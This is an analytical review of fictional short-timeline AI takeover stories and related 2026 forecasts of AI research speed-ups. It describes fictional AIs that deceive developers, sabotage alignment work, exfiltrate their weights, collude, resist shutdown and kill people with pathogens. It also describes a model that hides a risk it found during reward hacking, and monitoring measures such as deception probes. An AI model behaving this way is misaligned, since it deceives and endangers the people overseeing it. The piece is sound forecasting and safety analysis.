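# Short-timeline AI takeover stories, 2024 to 2026: how they work, how they differ from AI 2027, and what they share

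## What the stories are and who wrote them

A takeover vignette is a short, concrete story, with dates and events, of how an AI system could take control from humans. Researchers, forecasters and forum writers have published such stories since the end of 2023. In a typical one, a company builds an AI that can do the work of its own researchers, the AI turns out to have aims that nobody intended, and within a year or two people find that they can no longer simply switch it off. The best known is *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues. Some of the others came before it, and some follow its plot up to a chosen month and then diverge. Predecessors of the form include a 2022 story by the essayist Gwern Branwen about an AI called Clippy.

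### Between forecast and fiction

A forecaster normally spreads probability over many outcomes, while the writer of a vignette follows one course of events to the end. Each added detail makes the story less likely to come true exactly as written. If a plot has thirty steps, and each has a 90 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole plot has about a 4 per cent chance of coming true (0.9^30). This is not an estimate of the overall danger, since other plots may lead to the same outcome. For the same reason, neither a wrong detail nor a vivid one is strong evidence about how likely that outcome is.

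Kokotajlo and colleagues call their forecasting task impossible, compare it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go, and present their plot as one of many possible futures. They still say they aim for accuracy, unlike novelists, who may let an AI do whatever suits the drama. Readers of a vignette should ask whether each step could really follow from the one before, and the more careful writers help them by stating their assumptions and giving numbers.

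The border is blurry, though. Gabriel Mukobi's "Scale Was All We Needed, At First", published on the forum LessWrong in December 2023, is almost entirely dialogue between the director of a new federal institute and a scientist who has come to brief her. Mukobi labelled it hasty speculative fiction and expected most of its guesses to be wrong, but thought the exercise was useful for stretching the imagination about what could happen soon.

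The writers mostly hope to discover things they had not thought about. The abstract claim that a clever AI would find some way to win can leave out a step that anyone writing the story month by month has to fill in. This has worked at least once. In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, the company decides to shut down its misaligned AI, and the AI does not resist. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later story from Kokotajlo's own group, the AI Futures Project, describes what the AI might do instead. In a comment on that story, Kokotajlo called the lack of resistance in *AI 2027* a flaw and said he had not carefully considered, before reading the new story, how two misaligned AIs might come to cooperate.

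Kokotajlo and colleagues also made their predictions concrete so that people could judge years later who had been right, and they planned prizes for the best rival scenarios. They trust the method partly because of a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In it he correctly predicted chain-of-thought (models that reason step by step in text), sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs that cost $100 million, though he got many other things wrong. The record is good, but it is only one author's, and his correct predictions concern the AI industry and its technology, so they don't test whether he can foresee what a superhuman AI would do.

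Readers of Mukobi's story raised the worry that a compelling narrative makes its ending feel more likely than it is, and Mukobi agreed. The same worry applies to all of these stories.

### The vocabulary

Most of the stories assume a *short timeline*, in which AI able to do the work of top human experts arrives within a few years. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it; a fast takeoff lasts months. AI that does AI research drives takeoff. The *research speed-up* is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than without it, so a speed-up of 50 means about a year of progress in a week. Takeoff leads to *superintelligence*, AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

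The speed of an AI takeoff is separate from its timing, so a fast takeoff could begin in 2027 or in 2035. The AI Futures Project story's author thinks the plot depends more on how fast takeoff is than on the year it begins.

A *misaligned AI* pursues aims its developers did not intend, and *alignment* is the work of preventing that. A misaligned AI need not be hostile. In *AI 2027*, the model Agent-3 flatters its overseers and is honest only where training could check its honesty, but it does not plot against them. Its successor, Agent-4, understands that its goals differ from the company's and schemes to achieve them. *AI 2027* reserves the phrase "adversarially misaligned" for this second kind of misalignment.

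*Weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it. *Exfiltration* means copying a model's weights out of its developer's control, whether a spy or the model itself does it. In *rogue replication*, AI systems copy themselves across rented or stolen computers with no human in control.

A *warning shot* is a harmful but limited event that shows people the danger before it is too late to act. *Hard power* is the physical means of coercion, such as weapons, soldiers, robots and the industry that supports them. An AI that runs in datacentres has none at the start, so every writer has to explain how it gets some or does without. The *endgame* is the last stage of a story, from the decisive move to what becomes of humanity.

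### AI 2027 as the baseline

OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after his 2021 scenario, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. He could say little in public about the future while he worked there. In mid-2024 he left in a dramatic split and founded the AI Futures Project, a non-profit, to write the sequel he had promised. His co-authors were the forecaster Eli Lifland, the safety researcher Thomas Larsen, the Harvard student Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it readable. They wrote the story period by period until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis in assigned roles, and on comments from more than 100 readers.

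AI 2027 opens in mid-2025 with clumsy AI assistants. A fictional US company, OpenBrain, leads its rivals by three to nine months. It automates coding in March 2027, and in September it has Agent-4. Each copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about fifty times human thinking speed. Training rewarded Agent-4 for succeeding at hard tasks but could check its honesty only in a narrow range of cases, so it ends up caring about research progress and its own growing influence, and hardly at all about people. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging alignment work and describe them in a memo, which a whistleblower passes to the *New York Times* in October. A committee of company and government representatives must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese competitor two months behind.

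The story splits here. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4. Agent-5 wins the trust of officials and generals, then directs a vast build-up of robots and factories. It strikes a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart, and a joint successor replaces them both. In mid-2030 that successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

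In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, returns to a design whose reasoning people can read, and builds a superintelligence that obeys a small committee of executives and officials, so a few humans stay in charge. The authors, who recommend neither ending, wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. They then looked for the most likely way people could keep control from the same branching point.

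Many readers took the title AI 2027 as a predicted date. In a November 2025 note, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across the board), but that their medians were somewhat later. To use invented numbers, a forecaster might give AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 10 per cent in 2029 and 8 per cent in 2030, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The most likely year would be 2027, but AGI would have an 80 per cent chance of arriving later, and the median would be 2030, when the cumulative chance passes 50 per cent.

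The group has since moved from prediction to advice. In July 2026 it published a proposal to delay superintelligence to 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

### The other stories

Mukobi's story is set in 2024. OpenAI and Google DeepMind learn how to turn language models into agents that pursue any goal with a score attached. Safety staff walk out of OpenAI in June, hackers steal a model in July, and DeepMind's most advanced system escapes in late December. It calls itself ALICE and phones the president at New Year. When posting the story, Mukobi thought a one-year timeline was aggressive and guessed that about three years was more realistic. A reader who later returned to it found that many of its guesses about people had come true, but the technology had advanced more slowly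 than the story predicted.

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) moved the start to early 2025. This account of the story relies on other writers' summaries, not on Joshua Clymer's own text. A fictional company called OpenEye trains a model, U3, which soon does most of the company's research and hides its real aims by acting cooperative. People notice that they cannot follow its thinking, but competition keeps them from stopping. U3 secretly takes over the company's computers, copies itself to computers outside the company, stirs up conflict between the United States and China, and releases engineered pathogens in 30 large cities in June 2026. It defeats the survivors by the end of that year.

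The dates that Mukobi and Clymer set for their decisive events have passed, and the events did not happen. Their schedules were wrong, but the missed dates are weaker evidence against the mechanisms they describe, which could work just as well from a later start.

Two more stories start from *AI 2027* and change part of it. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* is by a blogger who expected a more chaotic future. In it, the first AIs escape human control in mid-2026, after a company publishes the weights of a capable model. Some people deploy it carelessly, others release copies on purpose to earn money or wage cyberwar, and by November about 100,000 copies are running. The author counts a copy as rogue if nobody can control what it does, even if it still sends its earnings to its owner. Larger events stay close to the original until Agent-4 escapes in October 2027. The superpowers fear it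 enough to cooperate in earnest, and the world settles into two balanced "half-worlds" under a superintelligence bound by a treaty.

A researcher who signs as Steven wrote the AI Futures Project story of early 2026 in a training programme for alignment researchers, with Kokotajlo and Lifland closely involved. Steven made two main changes to the assumptions of AI 2027: OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind, and Agent-4 fights its shutdown. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal its weights, allies with China's leading AI, and later offers its services to governments around the world. The crisis ends in a bargain that gives the two misaligned AIs rights to three quarters of outer space, while a mostly trustworthy American AI looks after Earth and the remaining quarter.

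Steven describes the two changes as independent variables and kept the original dates to make the comparison clearer. But Steven also made alignment slightly easier and the US government somewhat more competent, and gave AI persuasion a larger role, so readers cannot attribute the milder ending to the two main changes alone. Steven admits that the final bargain could equally well have collapsed into world war, and that he chose the version in which it holds largely because it was easier to model. Few vignette writers mention such choices, though most must face them.

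*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also contains a takeover story. Boaz Barak summarises it in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). An AI named Sable comes to want to escape, manipulates its own training to strengthen that desire, and gets copies of itself out. It then creates a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power and laboratories. It uses these to make itself more intelligent, then pursues its goals with robots and nanotechnology until humans can no longer live on Earth.

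| Story | Author and affiliation | Published | Period covered | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Scale Was All We Needed, At First" | Gabriel Mukobi, writing on LessWrong | December 2023 | January 2024 to New Year 2025 | To imagine one way AGI could arrive within a year |
| *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* | Clymer, Redwood Research | Early 2025 | Early 2025 to end of 2026 | To set out a plausible near-term takeover |
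| *AI 2027* | Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI Futures Project | April 2025 | Mid-2025 to 2030, with a glance at 2035 | Best guess, plus a more hopeful branch |
| *Rogue Replication Timeline* | Independent blogger | 2025 | Mid-2026 to the settlement of the solar system | Variation on *AI 2027*, to start a debate about rogue AI |
| The Sable story, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Yudkowsky and Soares, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 2025 | Near future | Illustration within a book-length argument |
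| *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* | Steven, with the AI Futures Project | Early 2026 | January 2027 to 2029, then the following decades | Variation on *AI 2027* with two main changes |

The table omits two works that are often mentioned alongside these. *A history of the future, 2025-2040*, by the blogger L Rudolf L, is as concrete as any story in the table but describes a different kind of future. Astral Codex Ten called its takeoff extremely slow and pointed out that it assumes people will solve alignment.

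*Catastrophe through chaos* (2025), by Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research, is a harder case. It describes in detail a world in which at least three companies are within six months of one another, and getting from AI that transforms the economy to superintelligence takes between six months and three years. Safety methods work well enough that everyone keeps deploying the next model, but not well enough for what comes after it. Hobbhahn does not say that catastrophe is the typical outcome, and he does not specify what would set it off, because in the catastrophe he considers most typical, no single failure explains the result.

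If Hobbhahn is right, any story with a clear villain and a decisive month will mislead readers about how things go wrong, however well its author has researched it. Barak leans the same way. If AI turns out very badly, he expects what he calls a "hot mess" of many smaller harms. A vignette can still help test whether a particular route to takeover is coherent, but it is a poor guide to how much of the total danger comes from that route.

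### Insiders and outsiders

Insiders, meaning people who work or have worked at an AI company, had a small part in writing these stories. Kokotajlo is one, but the biographies that his four co-authors published with *AI 2027* mention no job at an AI company. Clymer is an outside safety researcher. In the interview *Where Human Civilization Might Crumble First*, Daniel Faggella introduces him as a researcher at Redwood Research and formerly at METR, both research organisations independent of the AI companies. Hobbhahn is also an outsider.

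Experience inside an AI company should help most with the early chapters of a story, which cover how companies train and monitor their models and how the companies behave when a rival is close. Nobody can learn from it what a superintelligence would do in 2030. It also becomes outdated, and Kokotajlo's experience is from before mid-2024. Current employees know more, but their employer has a stake in what they conclude and may limit what they can say, as OpenAI did with Kokotajlo.

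Barak, who works at OpenAI and Harvard but speaks for neither here, finds Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI 2027* much more realistic than the Sable story because it relies less on a sudden jump in ability and more on a chain of ever more capable systems inside believable companies and security agencies. He doesn't think anyone can fully rule out such a course yet, but he thinks the last few years have made it less likely, and he expects that people on that path would see warning signs.

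## How AI research speeds itself up, and how fast each story runs

In nearly all of these stories, AI becomes dangerous quickly because it does the research that produces its successor. Each model is better at research than the last, so the next one arrives sooner. The speed of this loop largely determines how much time people have to notice and respond to a problem.

### The loop, step by step

Most AI research is trial and error. A researcher thinks of a change to how a model learns, codes it, trains a small model to see whether it helps, and studies the result to decide what to try next. Changes that keep helping go into the next large training run.

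AI takes over the coding first. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes this shift at the company. Staff used to copy snippets of code from chatbots, then began letting coding agents write entire files. Now their agents run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The company says its AI can't yet design and build its own successor, and that this outcome is not inevitable.

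Next, the AI takes over running the experiments. It starts the training runs, repairs the ones that crash and interprets the measurements, so work continues overnight unsupervised. Choosing which experiments to run is harder. Researchers call this skill *research taste*, and it matters because every experiment uses expensive chips. Someone with good taste might learn as much from ten experiments as a colleague learns from a hundred. Once AI has better taste than the best humans, people can contribute little to the research.

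The AI Futures Project tracks the loop with milestones defined by what a company would give up to keep using AI. The first, in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), is the Automated Coder, which arrives when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) includes a later milestone in its forecast, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which arrives when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best human team in the world without AI.

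A takeover also requires skills that have little to do with AI research, such as persuasion and biology. The stories assume that these skills improve along with everything else. One reason to expect this is that learning algorithms are general, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers invented to improve translation and which turned out to be good at generating images too.

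### The arithmetic of a speed-up

A year's worth of progress is what the company's people would achieve in a year without AI. The time it takes with AI is one year divided by the research speed-up, so it takes six months at a speed-up of 2 and 2.4 months at 5. Mukobi gave the same rule when discussing his story: at a speed-up of N, advances that would take human engineers 20 years take 20/N years. He thought the main uncertainty was what it takes to reach a large N.

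Progress takes much less time if the speed-up itself grows. Suppose a company starts at a speed-up of 2, and each year's worth of progress doubles it. The first year's worth takes six months, the second three, and the third one and a half. Five years' worth takes less than 12 months, compared with 30 months at a constant speed-up of 2. The doubling is hypothetical, and much of the dispute about takeoff is over whether anything like it will happen.

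In Mukobi's story, DeepMind has automated about half of its AI research by August 2024 and so works twice as fast. If AI does a share *p* of the work instantly, the speed-up is 1/(1 − *p*), so automating 80 per cent gives a speed-up of 5, and 90 per cent gives 10. By December the fictional company is advancing dozens or perhaps hundreds of times faster than people could alone. By that formula, AI must do more than 95 per cent of the work for a speed-up in the dozens, and more than 99 per cent for one in the hundreds.

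The formula also shows that a small part of the work can limit the overall speed-up. If waiting for chips to finish a training run takes up a fifth of a project's time, and AI can't shorten that wait, the speed-up can never exceed 5, even if AI does everything else instantly.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 in March 2027, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Its algorithmic progress is only 4 times as fast as normal, because better coding doesn't speed up the other parts of research. By September, with Agent-4, algorithmic progress is about 50 times as fast as normal. Overall AI progress speeds up by less, because it also depends on buying more chips, which AI researchers can't hurry much.

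### The stories on one timeline

| Story | AI takes over research | What follows | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukobi | August 2024: half of DeepMind's AI research | DeepMind announces on 26 December that the AI escaped over the weekend, and the AI phones the president at New Year | Four months to the escape |
| Clymer | October 2025: U3 writes almost all of OpenEye's code | U3 releases pathogens in June 2026 and wins by the end of the year | Eight months to the attack |
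| *AI 2027*, race ending | September 2027: each copy of Agent-4 outdoes every human researcher | The joint successor kills almost everyone in mid-2030 | Nearly three years |
| *Rogue Replication Timeline* | September 2027, as in *AI 2027* | Agent-4 escapes in October 2027 | One month to the escape |
| AI Futures Project story | September 2027, as in *AI 2027* | Agent-4 resists its shutdown, and the main events run until 2029 | Roughly two years |

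The starting points in the table are only roughly comparable, since an AI that writes nearly all of a company's code may still depend on people to choose the experiments. U3 also exists before its starting point in the table. OpenEye trains it in the first half of 2025, only about a year before it attacks.

The takeoff in *AI 2027* is fast, even though the story looks slow beside the others here. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) describes AI going from full coding automation to superintelligence within 2027. The AI then waits two and a half years, until it is sure of winning, whereas U3 is less patient. The two stories therefore differ mostly in what the AI does with its abilities, and much less in how quickly it acquires them.

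Two older stories show how much the loop can matter. In Gwern Branwen's story, Clippy improves itself on computers it has broken into and wipes out humanity within a month of its arrival. Samuel Hammond's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) assumes that shortages of data and computing power prevent a fast takeoff, so superintelligence comes long after the first human-level AI, which arrives around 2029. AI systems also escape in that story, but they are too weak to take over and are just one nuisance among many in a world that has had years to prepare.

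Steven, who wrote the AI Futures Project story, thinks the speed of takeoff matters more than the year, and simple arithmetic supports him. When the committee in *AI 2027* decides what to do about Agent-4, a Chinese competitor is two months behind. At a speed-up of 50, OpenBrain makes more than eight years' worth of algorithmic progress in two months. At a speed-up of 2, it makes four months' worth. A short pause would therefore give up a much larger advantage in the first case than in the second, whether the year is 2027 or 2035.

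### An insider's forecast

The vignette writers used a loop that others had already proposed as a serious forecast. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI until that spring, argued for it in the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, ten months before *AI 2027* appeared. He extended the trends of previous years and concluded that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that a leading company could then run the equivalent of about 100 million researchers.

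Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms were making AI training about three times as efficient each year, which compounds to a factor of roughly 100,000 in a decade. He thought automated researchers could make a decade of such progress in a year or less, a speed-up of about 10. Their workforce would be many thousands of times larger than any company's research staff, but he expected the supply of chips for experiments to limit the speed-up. He thought AI researchers would partly make up for this by avoiding bugs and choosing their experiments better.

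The essays turn to security, competition with China and a government-run AI project rather than narrating a takeover. They show that a former insider found the first half of the vignettes' plot credible, but they are not independent support for it, because Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI at the same time and extended many of the same trends.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

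### What researchers measured in 2026

Outsiders got a much better view of the loop in autumn 2026, when a small team from METR spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the team examined internal data on performance, staffing and training compute (the computing power used to train models), and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, and found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

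The estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when the analysis included other companies' models. The evidence also came mostly from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't fully check the result because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses these redactions and says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

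It nevertheless changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress to 1.7 times its historical pace. (On a logarithmic scale, 80 per cent of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) They put this five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been less than 4 per cent.

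Making 1.7 times the progress is different from having 1.7 times the productivity. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code, but the company's models improve only about twice as fast. Coding is only one part of research, so a large gain in coding produces only a modest gain in overall progress.

All the forecasters who wrote the update now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow things down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually everything before 2028. Several methods point to similar dates:

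- Extending the recent trend in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the share of Anthropic's research and development tasks that AI performs gives late 2027.
- Extending the speed-up that staff report in their own work gives mid-2028.
- The group's full model, restricted to courses that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, has a median of February 2027.

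The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods depend on figures from one company. Self-reports may also be too optimistic. The forecasters published in a hurry, warned of possible errors and could not confidently explain why their earlier model had failed.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) proposed a way to forecast from self-reported speed-ups. It takes how many times as fast a company's software engineers work with AI, subtracts 1, and assumes that the remainder keeps doubling at a steady rate. To use invented numbers, an engineer who now works 1.5 times as fast has a remainder of 0.5. After one doubling the engineer works twice as fast, after two, three times, and after three, five times. A small error in the doubling time moves the forecast date by many months.

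The group's timelines shortened sharply during 2026. At the start of the year, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder, the easier milestone, was late 2029. By spring it was mid-2028, and by November he and his colleagues expected the harder milestone in 2027. Shifts this large suggest that the next ones could also be large, in either direction.

Other measurements fit the stories less well. Lifland and Kokotajlo compared *AI 2027* with what happened in 2025 and found that measurable progress had moved at about 65 per cent of the story's pace. They raised this estimate to about 75 per cent in July 2026. If the world is behind the story on capabilities but ahead of it on the speed-up, the loop may have started at a lower level of ability than *AI 2027* predicted, or one of the measurements may be wrong.

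OpenAI's progress also looks different depending on the measure. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before the company trains it further for particular tasks. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports METR's estimate that this loss had been falling four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it had from 2022 to 2025. Tests of what the models could do showed no equivalent acceleration, and researchers do not agree on why. Pretraining loss alone would therefore suggest that takeoff had begun, even though the tests showed a much milder change.

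### Whether chips and experiments limit the loop

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer timeline. In the November debate that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil traced most of his disagreement with Kokotajlo to the *software-only singularity*, the idea that AI could keep improving itself with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed real-world data. Efficiency gains alone might then fit ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this more than a 10 to 20 per cent chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent.

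Evidence from Anthropic supports part of each view. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagined OpenBrain training Agent-1 with 4 × 10^27 operations, 200 times as many as GPT-4 needed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations each, less than a fortieth of Agent-1's total. Some of those models set new records. Kaplan was responding to Pachocki's proposal that companies use pretraining loss to help set common limits. His disclosure shows how far better algorithms can substitute for larger training runs.

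However, researchers need chips to test ideas for better algorithms as well as for the final training run. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and further training use so much of it. His figures show that not every advance needs a bigger training run, but they do not show that automated researchers could manage without more chips for experiments.

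Whether the loop accelerates or fades on a fixed stock of chips depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expresses this as a ratio:

*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research input

The loop speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as much research as the one before, but twice as many researchers are working on it, so it takes about 0.7 times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the next takes about four and the one after that three. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research as the last, so even with twice as many researchers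 the wait doubles, from six months to 12 and then 24. Only the first case produces the kind of takeoff that these stories depend on.

Nobody outside the companies can measure *r* well. One difficulty is that some algorithms help mainly in large training runs. In Davidson's invented example, a technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a much larger one four times as efficient. If companies discovered it and then bought many more chips, they would credit the algorithm with a gain that came partly from the chips. Estimates of *r* based on past data would then be too high for a future in which the chip supply stays nearly constant.

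Davidson accepts the objection but thinks its effect is small, because companies probably compare each new model with a fairly recent one. In another of his examples, the usual comparison shows about a threefold gain from a year of new algorithms, while the same comparison using the previous year's amount of computing power shows a 2.5-fold gain. He is guessing how companies make these comparisons, though, and asks them to publish the data. In *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast from Forethought, the research group where he works, Davidson and his colleague James Tillman also discuss whether automated researchers with small experiment budgets could find algorithms that help only at large scale.

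Even forecasters who expect a fast takeoff think chips affect its speed. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies move computing power from research on more capable models to customers and safety work. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap on such research from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. If they are right, people could slow the loop by restricting the chips used for it, but the supply of chips would not stop it by itself.

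Besides chips, a lack of good measurements could limit AI research. The critic Cindy Wu argues that most of the difficulty in AI research lies in turning vague goals into measurements that a model can't game. Patel replies that good measurements already exist, including pretraining loss and how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that training data has improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic data, which are ordinary work for machine-learning researchers.

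Pretraining loss only partly answers Wu's objection, because a model with a better loss can be less capable. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. An automated researcher that pursued loss alone would have picked GPT-4.5. The objection is strongest for abilities that are hard to score, such as long-term planning. METR's estimate does little to settle the matter, because it comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, where automated research should work best.

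The measured speed-up in AI research is about twofold, while the story in *AI 2027* requires a fiftyfold speed-up. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how likely AI companies are to get from twofold to fiftyfold soon. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029.

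## Whether people notice the danger, and what they do about it

A fast takeoff leaves people little time to notice that an AI has aims of its own. The stories differ in whether people notice and in how much noticing helps.

| Story | What people know before the decisive move | What they do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Clymer | They can't follow U3's thinking, but they don't know that it is disloyal or that copies have escaped | Carry on, because rivals are close |
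| Mukobi | DeepMind announces within days that its AI has escaped | DeepMind turns to hunting the AI, and the US government sets up a defence programme |
| *Rogue Replication Timeline* | They know of weak rogue AIs from mid-2026, and of Agent-4's escape in October 2027 | Carry on until Agent-4 escapes, then cooperate across borders |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | OpenBrain finds signs of sabotage, and the memo leaks | Vote 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 |
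| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | The same | Bring in outside researchers and shut Agent-4 down |
| AI Futures Project story | They know of four hospital deaths, a similar memo and the results of official tests | Shut Agent-4 down after copies have left |

A hidden takeover like the one in Clymer's story requires an AI that deceives well from the start and never slips. Suppose OpenEye's checks have a 5 per cent chance (an invented figure) of exposing U3 each week. About 35 weeks pass between October 2025, when U3 writes almost all the company's code, and its attack. If the checks are independent, U3 has only a 17 per cent chance of reaching the attack undetected (0.95^35). But if passing the first check means U3 can pass every later one of the same kind, its chance stays at 95 per cent. The plausibility of Clymer's story therefore depends more on how much a company's checks differ from one another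 than on how often it runs them.

The other writers have to explain why people lose control even though they know something is wrong. In Mukobi's story, people find out too late, a few days before the AI phones the president. In *AI 2027*, people have the same evidence in both endings, and the outcome depends on a committee's vote.

The *Rogue Replication Timeline* makes the boldest assumption, that people could live with rogue AIs for more than a year while the race between the leading companies goes on much as it does in *AI 2027*. Its author considers the early rogues too weak to be a major concern. In Samuel Hammond's *AI and Leviathan*, similarly weak escapees help set off a rush to nationalise computing and telecommunications. Neither writer has a precedent to draw on, so how strongly people would react to rogue AIs is mostly a guess.

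### Four deaths in intensive care

The AI Futures Project story has the most detailed account of people discovering the danger. Early in 2027, OpenBrain and its rival NeuroMorph give their models *neuralese*, a way of thinking in internal numbers as well as in written text. Neuralese makes the models more capable but leaves less of their reasoning for people to read. A third company, Elaris Labs, keeps its model's reasoning readable for a few months longer because it finds bad behaviour harder to catch when the reasoning is hidden.

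In May and June the companies release agents that can do much of the work of software engineers. Some executives want more time to fix the models' flaws, but they lose the argument to colleagues who fear losing customers and investors. A hospital network then asks NeuroMorph's model, Neuro-2, to update software in its automated drug-dispensing system. Neuro-2 removes a rarely triggered safety check to make the software faster. Weeks later, under heavy load, the system dispenses extra doses, and four intensive-care patients die. NeuroMorph's researchers find in the model's records that it had identified the risk of an overdose before removing the check and did not tell the engineers.

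The overdose comes from *reward hacking*, not a plot by Neuro-2. In reward hacking, a model scores well on a measure while defeating its purpose. Here, training rewarded fast code and never reproduced the conditions that led to the overdose.

The public is already angry about unemployment, and protests break out in several states. NeuroMorph takes Neuro-2 off the market. Congress makes the companies hand over their models' weights for national security tests and authorises $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI.

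NeuroMorph's safety team then discovers that the company had recently been seeing less reward hacking largely because its models had become better at hiding it. In response, the company raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 4 to 9 per cent, while Elaris devotes 7 per cent and OpenBrain only 3. NeuroMorph has particular success with *deception probes*, programs that check a model's internal activity for patterns that often accompany deceit. After more training, the next model, Neuro-3, seems to behave well, but the team can't rule out that its misalignment has only become more subtle. The company uses Neuro-3 for its research anyway, because OpenBrain is pulling ahead.

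Steven, the story's author, thinks events like the deaths would alert society to the danger, so the public and the government would respond more forcefully when worse news arrived. One reader disagreed, saying that four deaths would be in the news for only a day and that it might take about 10,000 to shift opinion. Even then, the reader expected the resulting policy to be wrong.

Real companies have reacted to less. After AI agents repeatedly broke into outside computer systems in the summer of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning (training by reward) to improve safety, as Cotra notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). This is some support for Steven, although slowing one kind of training is a much smaller step than shutting down a company's best model.

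### The memo and the mutual tests

At the end of September 2027, alignment researchers at OpenBrain circulate a memo about Agent-4, and on 10 October a whistleblower leaks it to the *New York Times*. OpenBrain locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share, so the copies can't use it to pass hidden messages. Some people dismiss the memo as science fiction, and the government wants more evidence. NeuroMorph and Elaris merge and adopt Elaris's model, Elara-3. The president then orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other's alignment.

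The Department of Energy supervises the tests. It starts several copies of each model, separates them from all other copies to prevent collusion, and gives them both models' memories and records. In a week, the two AIs run hundreds of tests that human researchers would have needed months to devise. Each tries to decode the other's neuralese memories, sets it realistic tasks while watching for sabotage, and searches its internal activity for deliberate deception.

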